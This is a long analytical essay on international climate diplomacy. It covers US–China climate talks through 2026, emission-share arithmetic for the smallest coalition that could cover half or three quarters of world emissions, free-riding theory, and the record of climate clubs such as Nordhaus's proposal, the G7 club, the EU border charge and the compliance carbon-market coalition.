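Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026. He and Trump set up new mechanisms for trade and investment and began a dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). They avoided climate but made a deal on coal purchases, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026). David Sacks, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026) that the meeting had almost no substance.

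On 19 November, with COP31 in its last days, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders had gathered. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point agreement. Under the second point, the three countries "plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products", such as petrol and diesel. The other points concern UN reform, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, and the agreement does not mention climate.

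The plan may not change much. Analysts quoted by Bloomberg noted that it has no quantities or timeline, and doubted that China, which has the most spare capacity to export fuel, would follow through soon (summarised in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026*, 2026). Xi had called for a green and low-carbon transition when he opened the regional summit that week.

Three of the world's four largest emitters had nevertheless agreed on something about energy, while nearly 200 governments in Antalya were failing to agree on a sentence about fossil fuels. All three produce large amounts of oil products, and the war in Iran had made fuel expensive. The group's very small size made agreement easier, as Naím had expected, but its members used it to pursue their shared interest in selling more fuel.

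### Emissions and investment across the breaks

In rounded estimates from the Global Carbon Project, the two countries did not do worse on carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels during the breaks in their bilateral talks. If the talks had strongly affected emissions, the countries' results should have been worse in those periods.

| Year | State of the talks | China (billion tonnes) | United States (billion tonnes) |
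|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Regular | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 2019 | Lapsed | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | Working group active | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| 2025 | Ended | 12.3 | 5.0 |

China's emissions grew by just under 3% a year between 2016 and 2019, when the two governments were barely talking, and at almost the same rate over the next five years, when talks were under way most of the time. Chinese emissions levelled off only as the talks ended, because new solar and wind power had begun to cover most of the growth in electricity demand. American emissions fell after 2019, first because of the pandemic and then because power companies kept closing coal plants. They rose again in 2025, when a cold winter and new data centres increased demand for energy.

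Investment in clean energy followed domestic subsidies. BloombergNEF, a research company, found that China's spending on renewable power fell by more than a third between 2017 and 2019, after the government cut its support for solar. American spending reached a record in 2019, in the middle of Trump's first term, as developers hurried to qualify for tax credits before the credits shrank. China installed a record 87 gigawatts of solar power in 2022, the year it suspended the talks, and about 217 gigawatts in 2023. In 2025, by a wider measure that includes electric cars and power grids, China invested about $800 billion and the United States about $380 billion.

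These comparisons are crude. A good agreement might take years to affect emissions because power stations last for decades, and nobody can observe what either country would have done without the talks. But the comparisons support Alex Wang's prediction that tension would not slow China's efforts. According to Carbon Brief, the IEA expects China's energy emissions to peak before 2030 and fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035 under China's current policies, and those policies do not depend on an agreement with Washington.

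The United States cut its emissions by a little under 20%, short of its 2014 target of at least 26%. China's emissions may already have peaked, several years earlier than it promised in 2014. During Kerry's tenure, Asia Society had reported that Chinese officials seriously doubted whether any American climate promise could last, and their doubts proved justified.

The talks probably had more effect on the form of China's promises. In September 2025, eight months after Trump returned to office, Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. The target covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, as China had promised at Sunnylands, although the EU had also asked for this.

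Most analysts thought the cut was too small for the Paris temperature limits. Bruegel's *Convergence, not alignment* (2025) argues that the second American exit may have only a modest direct effect on emissions but badly damages the credibility of the whole system, because other countries will ask why they should promise more than the minimum. The World Resources Institute's *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions* finds that China has become more cautious and transactional, and attributes this to slower economic growth as well as rivalry with the United States. If American negotiators had still been taking part, they would have pressed China for a larger cut, though a cautious government might have chosen the same target anyway.

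## Changing emission shares and the smallest sufficient coalition

In 2005 China and the United States each emitted about a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. By 2024 China's share was a third, nearly three times the American share. The change affects which countries a small climate coalition needs, including whether it needs the United States.

### Working out the number

A magic number depends on the chosen measure of emissions and level of coverage, *q*. Countries are ranked by their shares, so that *s*₁ is the largest, *s*₂ the next largest and so on. Adding the shares from the top until they reach *q* gives the magic number, which is the smallest *m* for which *s*₁ + … + *s*ₘ ≥ *q*. No other group of *m* or fewer countries covers a larger share of emissions, because the top *m* countries are the largest emitters.

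The shares below are for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, with the EU's current 27 members counted as one. They come from the *2025 report* of EDGAR, an EU emissions database. The report's country table covers 2005 and 2015 but not 2009, so the 2009 figures are straight-line estimates between those two years. They probably understate China's share a little, because 2009 was a recession year. PBL's *No growth in total CO2 emissions in 2009*, a Dutch government study, found that emissions that year fell by 7% in the rich OECD countries and rose by 9% in China.

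The last column covers all greenhouse gases in 2025, from the database's next release, as summarised in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). Brazil's figure in that column is for 2024.

| Share of world emissions (%) | Fossil CO2, 2005 | Fossil CO2, 2009 (estimate) | Fossil CO2, 2024 | All greenhouse gases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20.8 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 29.5 |
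| United States | 19.6 | 17.2 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| EU | 12.3 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| India | 4.1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Russia | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Indonesia | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Brazil | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In both 2009 and 2024, the smallest coalition that accounted for at least half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions had three members. In 2009, China and the United States together emitted 41.9%, and the EU brought the total to 52.5%. In 2024, the two countries emitted 44.8%, and India, which had overtaken the EU, brought the total to 52.8%.

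About a dozen emitters account for 75% of emissions, the level Naím chose. In 2009 the six largest (China, the United States, the EU, Russia, India and Japan) produced 66.8%. Canada, South Korea, Iran, the United Kingdom and Mexico brought the total to 74.9%, so the group needed a twelfth member, Saudi Arabia. In 2024 the same six produced 66.5%, and 11 members were enough, because Iran, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Canada brought the total to 75.2%. The drop from 12 to 11 means very little, since the 2009 figures are estimates and the first 11 that year fell short by only a tenth of a percentage point.

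The size of the smallest sufficient coalition depends much more on the share of emissions it must cover than on the year. After the first six members, each new one adds about 2% or less, so the group grows quickly as the target rises. In 2024, covering 90% of emissions would have taken about 30 members.

### Which countries are indispensable

A country is an indispensable member at coverage *q* if all the other countries together fall short of *q*. When *q* is 75%, this means a country with more than about 21.7% of emissions. The threshold would be 1 − *q*, or 25%, if every tonne belonged to some country, but 3.3% of EDGAR's total comes from international aviation and shipping, which the database does not assign to any country.

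The table shows how much the other countries could cover if one of the four largest emitters stayed out.

| Absent member | Most the others could cover, 2009 (estimate) | Most the others could cover, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 72.0% | 63.6% |
| United States | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| EU | 86.1% | 90.5% |
| India | 91.6% | 88.7% |

At a 75% threshold, only China is indispensable in either year. The result is clear for 2024, but for 2009 it is close and depends on the data. Grist put China's 2009 share at nearly a quarter, but figures from the U.S. Department of Energy imply about 23%, which would have left the other countries with about 77%, just enough to reach the threshold without China.

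The United States fails the test in both years, so a coalition without it can still cover 75% of emissions. In 2024 the smallest such coalition would have had 23 members, including Vietnam, Malaysia, Egypt, Kazakhstan and Iraq, compared with 11 if the United States took part. In 2009 it would have had nearly 40. The fall in the US share has therefore made a coalition without the United States easier to assemble, but still much harder than one with it.

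No single member is indispensable to a coalition that must cover 50% of emissions. Without the United States, the smallest such coalition needs only one more member than it would with it. China, India, the EU and Russia together had 52% in 2024. Without China, it would take 18 members to reach 50%. At 90%, China, the United States and India are all indispensable. Whether the world can go ahead without the United States therefore depends on the share of emissions required. The Paris Agreement required 55% to take effect.

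### How the measure changes the answer

The table compares the results for several measures. Some of the figures are minimums, because the published rankings cover only the largest emitters.

| Measure | Members for 50% | Members for 75% | Indispensable at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2 in 2024, EU as one | 3 | 11 | China |
| Fossil CO2 in 2024, EU as 27 | 3 | 15 | China |
| All greenhouse gases in 2025, EU as one | 4 | At least 13 | China |
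| CO2 since 1850, including land use, EU as 27 | At least 6 | At least 12 | Nobody |

Counting the EU's members separately would have made an even bigger difference in 2009, raising the number of emitters needed to cover 75% of emissions from 12 to 18, close to Naím's figure of about 20. Counting the EU as one is closer to how the UN talks work, because its members submit a joint pledge. But it hides some of the bargaining, since 27 governments have to settle the EU's position before the EU can offer anything to others.

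Methane and other gases make up about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Including them lowers China's share by a few percentage points and spreads the rest more widely. Brazil's share doubles, largely because of methane from its cattle. China, the United States and India together then account for 48.9% of the total, so a group needs the EU as well to reach half. According to EU Reporter, the eight largest emitters produced 66.2% of all greenhouse gases in 2024. The smallest of the eight produced about 2%, so reaching 75% would take at least five more emitters.

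Land use is harder to include because researchers disagree about what to count. The Global Carbon Project estimates that deforestation and other changes in land use add about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, bringing the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, compared with 38.2 billion from fossil sources alone (CSIRO, *Global carbon budget*, 2026). In the EU database, land use added only 0.9 billion tonnes to the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from the carbon dioxide that growing forests absorb, which some researchers credit to the countries that manage the forests and others treat as part of nature. *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained* (Lamb, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) examines how such choices produce different national totals.

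Counting deforestation makes Brazil and Indonesia more important, but it does not make China dispensable. China produces about 32% of fossil carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. If its land use added nothing, its share of fossil and land-use emissions combined would be about 28%. A very generous credit for China's new forests could bring that close to 25%.

Cumulative emissions give a very different ranking. Carbon Brief's *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?* (2021) added up carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and land use since 1850. The United States had released about 20% of the total, followed by China with 11%, Russia with 7%, Brazil with 5% and Indonesia with 4%. No country's share exceeds 25%, so a coalition could cover 75% of cumulative emissions without any one of them. Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on greenhouse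 gas emissions and their climate impacts* estimates how much warming each country has caused, including from methane and nitrous oxide, and also puts the United States, China and Russia in the top three.

Developing countries have long used cumulative emissions to argue about who should pay, but these totals are less useful for choosing a group to cut emissions, because countries can only cut future emissions. The United States has a much larger share of past emissions than of current ones, so its departure matters more to a coalition that raises money according to historical responsibility than to one that aims to cover current emissions.

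If future emissions are the main concern, growth in emissions matters too. Between 2015 and 2024, the world's annual fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose by 3.3 billion tonnes. China and India together added almost that much. Increases in countries such as Indonesia, Russia and Vietnam roughly offset falls in the United States, the EU and Japan. A group chosen by growth alone would leave out most of the rich countries that Naím's method selects.

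China may soon drop out of such a group as well. CSIRO reports that China's emissions will probably fall by 0.9% in 2026, while India's rise by 4.4%. India's emissions have grown by 3.5% a year over the past decade. If they kept growing at that rate and American emissions stayed level, India would overtake the United States in about 2035.

Two sources disagree on whether American emissions are rising or falling in 2026, though both use the same Global Carbon Project estimates. CSIRO reports a 1.3% rise, but attributes the change to a fall in emissions from coal. *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) reports a fall. A fall is more likely, because a 1.3% rise would not fit the 0.4% drop that both sources give for the world.

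### Why the membership lists aged

The Major Economies Forum's 17 members in 2009 included the EU and four of its member states (France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom). If the EU and those four states are counted as one economy, the forum represented 13 economies. It now represents 14, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

These economies produced about 78% of fossil carbon dioxide in 2009 and 77% in 2024. Their share held steady mainly because China's emissions grew so quickly. The other members' combined share fell from about 54% to 44%.

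The ranking below China and the United States has changed a good deal. British emissions fell by almost half between 2005 and 2024, while Vietnam's more than quadrupled and Saudi Arabia's nearly doubled. With the EU counted as one, four of today's 17 largest emitters were never among the forum's original members:

| Rank in 2024 | Outside the forum's original 17 | Share of fossil CO2 |
|---|---|---|
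| 7 | Iran | 2.1% |
| 9 | Saudi Arabia | 1.6% |
| 14 | Turkey | 1.2% |
| 16 | Vietnam | 1.1% |

Australia now ranks 17th and the United Kingdom 19th. France has its own seat in the forum but emits slightly less than Poland, which has no seat of its own.

A group with fixed membership would have become outdated much faster if it had aimed to include the countries whose emissions were growing. The forum's members in 2009 were also large economies with influence in the UN talks, and the United Kingdom and France still have that influence. Removing a government is awkward, so a host can more easily invite newcomers as guests, as Biden did with Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Vietnam.

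Updating the forum's membership to match current emissions would add little coverage. The 14 largest emitters in 2024 produced 78.8% of fossil carbon dioxide, only two percentage points more than the forum's 14 economies. To gain that, the forum would have to replace the United Kingdom, Australia and South Africa with Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Few diplomats would expect that change to make an ambitious agreement more likely.

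### Large emitters that do not want to act

Emission shares show which countries matter most to a deal, but not which ones want it. The 11 members that reached 75% in 2024 include the United States, which is leaving the UN climate convention; Russia and Saudi Arabia, which blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the Antalya Pact; and Iran, which signed the Paris Agreement but never ratified it. The other seven produce 55% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide.

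A coalition could reach 75% without any single one of the four, but the test removes only one country at a time. If all four stayed out, all other countries together would cover 76.2%. If another country with emissions as large as Canada's also stayed out, the rest could not reach 75%.

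## Why a small group did not by itself end free-riding

A coalition of major emitters can cover 75% of the world's emissions and still fall apart, because each member may do better by leaving.

### A worked example

Suppose cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a country $40 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, including $10 of damage to that country. If it acts alone, it loses $30 on every tonne it cuts.

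Now suppose the country belongs to a group whose members would together suffer $75 of the damage. Whenever a member cuts a tonne, the group spends $40 and avoids $75 of damage, a gain of $35. This group passes Hardin's test, because its members together gain from cutting even if the rest of the world does nothing. But if the country stops cutting while the others continue, it saves $40 a tonne and suffers only $10 of extra damage, so it is $30 a tonne better off, just as it would be without the group. Every member with a similar share of the damage has the same incentive to stop.

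A club benefit worth more than $30 a tonne would remove the incentive to leave. If leaving cost the country $35 in lost trade for every tonne it stopped cutting, it would be $5 a tonne worse off than if it stayed.

A threat by the others to stop cutting too could have the same effect. Each tonne they no longer cut does the country $10 of damage, so it should stay if abandoning one tonne of its own cuts would lead them to abandon more than three of theirs.

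But the others may not carry out that threat. Without the country, the remaining members still avoid $65 of damage with each $40 they spend, so they would hurt themselves by stopping. The threat is credible only if the group was barely worth forming. If the members would together suffer $45 of the damage and one with a $10 share leaves, the rest avoid only $35 of damage with each $40 they spend, so they have no reason to go on. This kind of threat can therefore hold together only a small group.

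The economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "small coalition paradox". If damage is proportional to the size of each economy, a country with 10% of the world economy bears 10% of the damage from each tonne emitted. Acting alone, it will pay no more than that to avoid emitting a tonne, or $10 if the worldwide damage is $100. In a world of ten equal countries, each would therefore apply a tenth of the carbon price that would be best for everyone. For economies of their actual sizes, Nordhaus estimates that the average price would be about 12% of the global optimum.

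Cooperation without penalties improves on this only slightly. In a version of the model where each further cut in emissions costs a country more than the last, the only stable groups of identical countries have two or three members. Ten identical countries would pair off and raise the average carbon price from 10% to 20% of the best level. Nordhaus suggests that the United States and China might have formed such a pair with their 2014 deal, although domestic policy explains most of what the two governments promised.

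Governments meet year after year, so in theory they could reward and punish each other's past behaviour and sustain deeper emissions cuts. Nordhaus doubts this would work among a large number of countries, because a government that punishes a defector by emitting more also damages its own climate.

### Why early trade talks went better

Supporters of small groups often cite the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whose founders completed five negotiating rounds in its first 20 years. Falkner accepts that the small number of important players made bargaining easier but gives more weight to what they were bargaining over. Each government that lowered its tariffs gained access to other members' markets, usually within a few years, and the members could deny that access to outsiders. Climate negotiators have mainly had to divide costs, with few economic gains to offer in the short or medium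 term.

Members of the trade pact so already had the equivalent of the $30 club benefit. If a climate group copied the pact's size but not its rewards, its members would have the same incentives as before.

The comparison has become less discouraging as clean energy has become cheaper. If new technology lowers the cost of cutting a tonne from $40 to $8, the country in the example gains $2 by cutting that tonne on its own, so nobody needs to reward or threaten it. This fits the record of solar power, which spread fastest when it became cheap, however the climate talks were going.

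### From conditional offers to tariffs

After Copenhagen, researchers who favoured small groups paid more attention to what members would gain by joining and lose by leaving. In 2011, David Victor set out a plan for conditional offers that would start with countries that were already enthusiastic. As Hovi and colleagues explain, governments would promise policies, which they control, instead of emission levels, which also depend on the weather and the economy.

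Victor's conditional offers are a milder version of the threat in the example, since a country that does less can expect the others to do less too. He also wanted benefits reserved for members, including low tariffs on clean technology, linked emissions trading systems, and border taxes to protect their industries from competitors in countries with weaker rules.

Nordhaus relied on penalties. Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, which each could reach through a tax, emissions trading or both. They would put the same percentage tariff on everything they imported from non-members. A tariff based on the carbon in each product would be too weak, he argued, because most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, for example, so a carbon tariff would barely affect its coal-fired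 power stations.

A tariff also avoids the problem with threatening to stop cutting emissions, because members would have a selfish reason to impose it. A large importer can gain from a small tariff, since foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business.

Nordhaus illustrates the effect with the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries, at a carbon price of $25. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

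| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| **Total without a tariff** | **−1.2** | **+7.0** |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **+35.5** | **−8.6** |

Most of the United States' gain from joining comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders, so the gain would shrink as they joined. But the penalty for leaving would remain. If every other region belonged, a 2% tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year, more than the $8.2 billion it would save by staying out.

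Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price.

| Minimum carbon price (per tonne) | Tariff that secured all or nearly all of the possible economic gain | Cut in emissions if every region joined |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 3% | 9% |
| $25 | 3% | 18% |
| $50 | 5% | 36% |
| $100 | Little gain except at the highest rates tested, up to 10% | 72% |

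At a target carbon price of $100, cutting emissions cost so much that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. With few members charging it, the tariff did little harm to outsiders. At mid-range tariff rates, the global average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. Nordhaus's model therefore supports a club that makes moderate cuts, but gives much weaker support for one pursuing the net zero goal that governments adopted in Paris later that year.

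Willingness to join also varied by country. Across all combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% of cases, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and India in 53%. South Africa joined in only 45%, because its economy emits a lot of carbon for its size.

### Retaliation and trade law

These results depend on Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders would not retaliate against the tariff. He wanted governments to amend trade law to allow such a tariff and forbid retaliation, but many of the countries the tariff was meant to pressure would have to consent to those amendments.

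Falkner thinks outsiders would be more likely to challenge the tariff than to join the club. The United States, China and India challenged the EU when it tried to bring foreign airlines into its emissions trading system, and the EU backed down. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions never faced such a challenge, but all the major economies had agreed to be bound by that treaty. The airline dispute supports Falkner's concern, although it does not prove that a club with many more members would also back down.

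In *Climate clubs*, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021) think that clubs with binding rules, rewards and penalties are the least politically feasible kind. In their view, Nordhaus explains how such a club would work once it existed but not how governments would come to create it. Of the 24 academics, officials and diplomats they interviewed, 17 said they were unfamiliar with the idea of a climate club.

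Later designs would require less of reluctant countries. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) proposes that a second tier of countries could avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. First-tier members would then have a reason to raise their own price, because second-tier countries would have to raise theirs to avoid tariffs. Iverson finds that the first tier would consist of the United States and the EU, and that the world would cut emissions four and a half times as much as without coordination. That first tier is unavailable for now because the United States is outside the Paris Agreement.

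*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (Tarr 2026) proposes a club whose members would have to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Members would put high tariffs on non-members' carbon-intensive goods and a surcharge of up to 10% on most of non-members' other exports. This penalty is much larger than the one Nordhaus needed at moderate carbon prices, so it would give outsiders a stronger reason both to join and to retaliate.

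### Simulating how a club might grow

Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz, Håkon Sælen and Arild Underdal asked whether a few enthusiastic countries could attract others without punishing them. In their computer model, every member of a climate club spends 1% of its GDP on cutting emissions. The founders, such as the United States or the EU, do so at first without asking for anything in return. Other countries join only if their private benefits exceed the cost. As the club grows, countries that stayed out can reconsider, and the founders leave if they end up worse off than they would be without the club.

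The team tested three ways to attract members, which Hovi and colleagues summarise in their review.

| Incentive | Result |
|---|---|
| Trade benefits for members only | Nearly all the groups of founders tested built clubs covering a third to two thirds of world emissions |
| Promises to cut more if others join | Usually ineffective alone, although a US–EU club could attract China |
| Trade benefits and conditional promises together | Clubs often covered about 80% of emissions |
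| Payments to countries that join | The EU or the United States alone could finance a club covering more than 50% of emissions, for $60–70 billion a year |

Payments work well in the model because they go only to countries that would otherwise stay out. In the worked example, an outsider needs a little over $30 to cut a tonne, and the group avoids $75 of damage when it does, so both sides can gain from a deal. But each member would prefer somebody else to pay, which is another form of free-riding. This problem does not arise in the simulation when a single founder pays the whole bill.

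Nordhaus left payments out of his club because he thought they would make it unstable. He imagines three countries that share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority vote. Two could vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and another pair could then overturn that division. His objection applies best to a group that keeps renegotiating how to share its gains. It is weaker against a founder that offers each newcomer a fixed sum, though the newcomer could still ask for more later.

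The promising results depend on some generous assumptions:

- **Founders are willing to start at a loss.** The $60–70 billion equals 0.3–0.4% of the American or European GDP of the time, so the founder would also be spending roughly $180 billion a year on its own cuts.
- **Cutting emissions pays well.** If every country joined, the world would avoid damage worth three times what it spent. Conditional promises work better still if the avoided damage is greater.
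- **The trade benefits are large.** Clubs covering a third to two thirds of emissions needed benefits about as large as the expected gains from a US–EU trade agreement that the two sides never concluded. Reaching about 80% generally took somewhat larger benefits, and attracting every country took benefits about 50% larger than those gains.
- **Members keep their promises.** The model has no members that join for the benefits and then fail to cut emissions.

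The founders' size matters too. A few large economies offer a valuable market and produce a large share of emissions, so their decisions can change what is worthwhile for other countries. When the researchers made all countries identical in the simulations, the results were far worse. This partly supports Naím's emphasis on the most influential countries, provided those countries are also enthusiastic. The United States was one of the best founders in the simulations, but in 2026 its government is trying to remove climate from international agendas.

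### The G7's Climate Club

In June 2022 G7 leaders announced plans for an "open" Climate Club. Germany had favoured a club built around carbon pricing, but the United States had no national carbon price. According to Mining Technology, part of the statement seemed to have been written for an American government that had no plans for emissions trading but did not want to be hurt by the EU's border charge. Reuters' *G7 establishes Climate Club to support green transition* reports that the G7 established the club that December and invited other states with ambitious climate policies to join.

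The club took the name of Nordhaus's proposal but left out its minimum price and tariff. It mainly helps governments compare policies and find money for cleaner heavy industry. The OECD's *Climate Club Financial Toolkit 2026 Update* collects financial instruments and case studies for developing economies, with new assessments of cement, steel and petrochemicals. This may help a government that already wants to build a clean steel plant, but it gives a reluctant government very little reason to build one, because a country that stays out of the club loses almost nothing.

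The G7 has become a less useful sponsor. In April 2026 a French minister said climate change would be off the agenda at its Paris talks to avoid a clash with the United States, according to Carbon Pulse's *Climate change off the agenda at G7 Paris talks* (2026).

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism has a financial penalty, although the EU designed it mainly to protect its own producers from competitors that pay less for their emissions. It covers goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers will have to pay the EU's carbon price on the emissions from making these goods, less any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU price is €80 for each, the charge at the full rate is €160. If the producer's own government already charges €30 per tonne of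 carbon dioxide, the EU charge falls to €100, and that government keeps the other €60.

The charge therefore gives foreign governments a fairly weak reason to introduce their own carbon price, because it applies only to goods sold to the EU. If a country sends a tenth of its steel there, a charge of €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide averages only €8 per tonne across all its steelmaking emissions. Nordhaus saw this weakness in carbon tariffs.

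The charge has applied to imports since January 2026, but the EU is phasing it in until 2034 and will not sell the first certificates until February 2027. It is too early to measure the effect on trade or emissions. The Salata Institute's *Putting climate coalitions into practice* reports that 11 other countries, including the United Kingdom, Australia, Thailand and Turkey, are considering similar measures.

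Carbon pricing spread while governments were preparing for the EU's border charge. The European Commission's *How EU climate diplomacy is driving carbon pricing around the world* reports that the share of world emissions subject to a carbon price rose from 24% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, partly because China was extending its trading system beyond power stations. The EU probably deserves some credit, but China had been developing emissions trading since 2013, long before the border charge. The coverage figure also counts very low prices the same as high ones.

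The charge has also strained the EU's relations with developing countries, whose exporters face costs they had no part in setting. Small producers may struggle to document their emissions.

### The carbon-market coalition

At COP30 in November 2025, Brazil, China, the EU and several other governments agreed to set up the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets. In a compliance market, the law requires companies to hold permits for their emissions. According to the Salata Institute's *Harvard-MIT research shapes COP30 initiative on carbon market integration* (2025), the first signatories produced roughly 40% of world emissions.

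The coalition organised quickly. ICAP's *EU, Brazil, and China formally launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets* describes its founding meeting in Florence on 7 May 2026, where Germany and New Zealand joined the three founders. In September, its members met in Wuhan, China, and adopted a work plan for 2026–2030 (WRI, 2026). Zhang reports that Indonesia and South Korea joined at COP31, and that the coalition then had 13 members and 34 observers. The members produced about 47% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2024.

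Members take on few obligations. The founding declaration, the Ministério da Fazenda's *Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*, commits governments to exchange experience on carbon pricing, emissions accounting and offsets, and to explore how their markets could work together in the long term. It contains no minimum price, border charge or penalty. A country like the one in the worked example could join and still save $30 a tonne by not cutting emissions.

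Shared accounting could still make a stronger club possible, because governments must agree on how to measure emissions before they can enforce a common carbon price or adjust a border charge fairly. Florentine Koppenborg, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), argues that the coalition could develop into a working carbon-pricing club. TUM's *Dr Florentine Koppenborg publishes article in Nature Climate Change* summarises her view that economists spent a decade perfecting politically infeasible designs.

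The Global Climate Policy Project's *Building a Climate Coalition* (2025), a Harvard–MIT report that influenced the coalition, proposes the stronger terms. Members would set a minimum carbon price for steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser and put border charges on non-members' products. Poorer members could start with a lower price and receive money and technology. The researchers estimate that this would cut emissions in those industries about seven times as much as current policies do, while reducing members' output by less than 2%.

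The cut would still come to only about 1.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, roughly what Canada emits. But members and other countries with carbon charges would raise nearly $200 billion a year, mostly from their own industries. China would collect the largest share, giving its government a financial reason to take part.

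## What researchers found when they assessed the small groups

Unger (2026), in *Climate club politics*, reviewed 136 publications on climate clubs and found that most analyse a hypothetical club, often with an economic model. Only a few examine existing groups in depth. Researchers who have studied real groups mostly agree that these helped governments talk and share knowledge but did little to cut emissions. Several of these researchers relied on one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be.

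### The first reviews, 2012–2014

In 2012 Weischer, Morgan and Patel examined 17 groups, including the G20, the Major Economies Forum, the Clean Energy Ministerial and the Asia-Pacific Partnership. Their summary, the World Resources Institute's *Two Degrees Clubs*, divides the groups into dialogue forums, where governments learn each other's positions, and implementation groups, which run joint programmes or projects. The researchers asked whether the groups were cutting emissions fast enough to keep warming below 2°C. By that standard, all 17 delivered "incremental rather than transformational change".

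The three researchers proposed four criteria for a more effective group: a goal that matched the climate science, specific conditions for joining, substantial benefits for members only, and a plan to start with easy tasks and expand. They thought existing groups focused too much on who belonged and too little on what the group did. They preferred to start with a few countries that already intended to act, rather than with the largest emitters, as Naím had proposed.

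In 2013 Happaerts and Bruyninckx tested whether the Major Economies Forum had the advantages that supporters claim for small groups, such as a well-chosen membership and a narrow agenda. They found that its agenda was almost as broad as that of the UN talks and that its members brought the same disputes with them. They concluded that the forum "hardly surpasses the status of a discussion forum" and saw no reason why the same discussion could not take place in the G20. Some participants also complained of disorganised meetings and last-minute changes of venue. The evidence was modest. It came from master's theses and a limited number of interviews with delegates from Belgium, which had no seat of its own in the forum.

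Andresen (2014), in *Exclusive Approaches to Climate Governance*, asked whether small groups solved the climate problem better than the UN talks did. He considered the Asia-Pacific Partnership, the forum, the G20 and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, which six governments had launched in 2012 to reduce short-lived pollutants such as methane and soot. According to Hovi and colleagues, he judged that the groups had mostly been "discussion clubs" with very little effect on emissions. He thought the conflicts of interest over climate were too severe for institutional design to remove. But he saw some value in the groups as places to learn, because they showed that practical work in particular industries could supplement the UN talks.

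Van Asselt reviewed nine venues for the American organisation C2ES in May 2014. He credited the forum with helping to build consensus before Copenhagen, for example on how to measure and verify emission cuts, but found that it had produced no common positions since. His review also covered much larger bodies, including the International Maritime Organization, which had 170 members. In 2011 it adopted mandatory energy-efficiency rules for ships, something the forum never attempted. These were the first compulsory international rules on an industry's greenhouse gases to cover both developed and developing countries. According to one of the organisation's own studies, the rules would lower ships' annual carbon dioxide emissions by 13–23% between 2020 and 2030, compared with business as usual.

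Some developing countries objected to the shipping rules, but the organisation adopted them by majority vote. The forum's 17 members had no procedure for majority votes, and they were discussing whole economies instead of one industry. This suggests that the voting rule and the subject can matter more than the number of countries taking part.

### Later reviews and their sources

Hovi and colleagues applied a stricter test in 2016. They call an agreement effective only if it substantially reduces world emissions, either in its own lifetime or by preparing the way for a later agreement that does. To reduce emissions directly, an agreement needs broad participation by major emitters, deep cuts and high compliance. They found that small groups had been no more effective at cutting emissions than the UN talks. The UN talks had set a low standard, since the Kyoto Protocol's first targets covered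 countries with only about 20% of world emissions and required them to cut emissions by roughly 5% from 1990 levels.

Researchers added that most of these groups were not clubs in the strict sense theorists use. Nobody has tried a club with real penalties and benefits, so the record is weak evidence against one.

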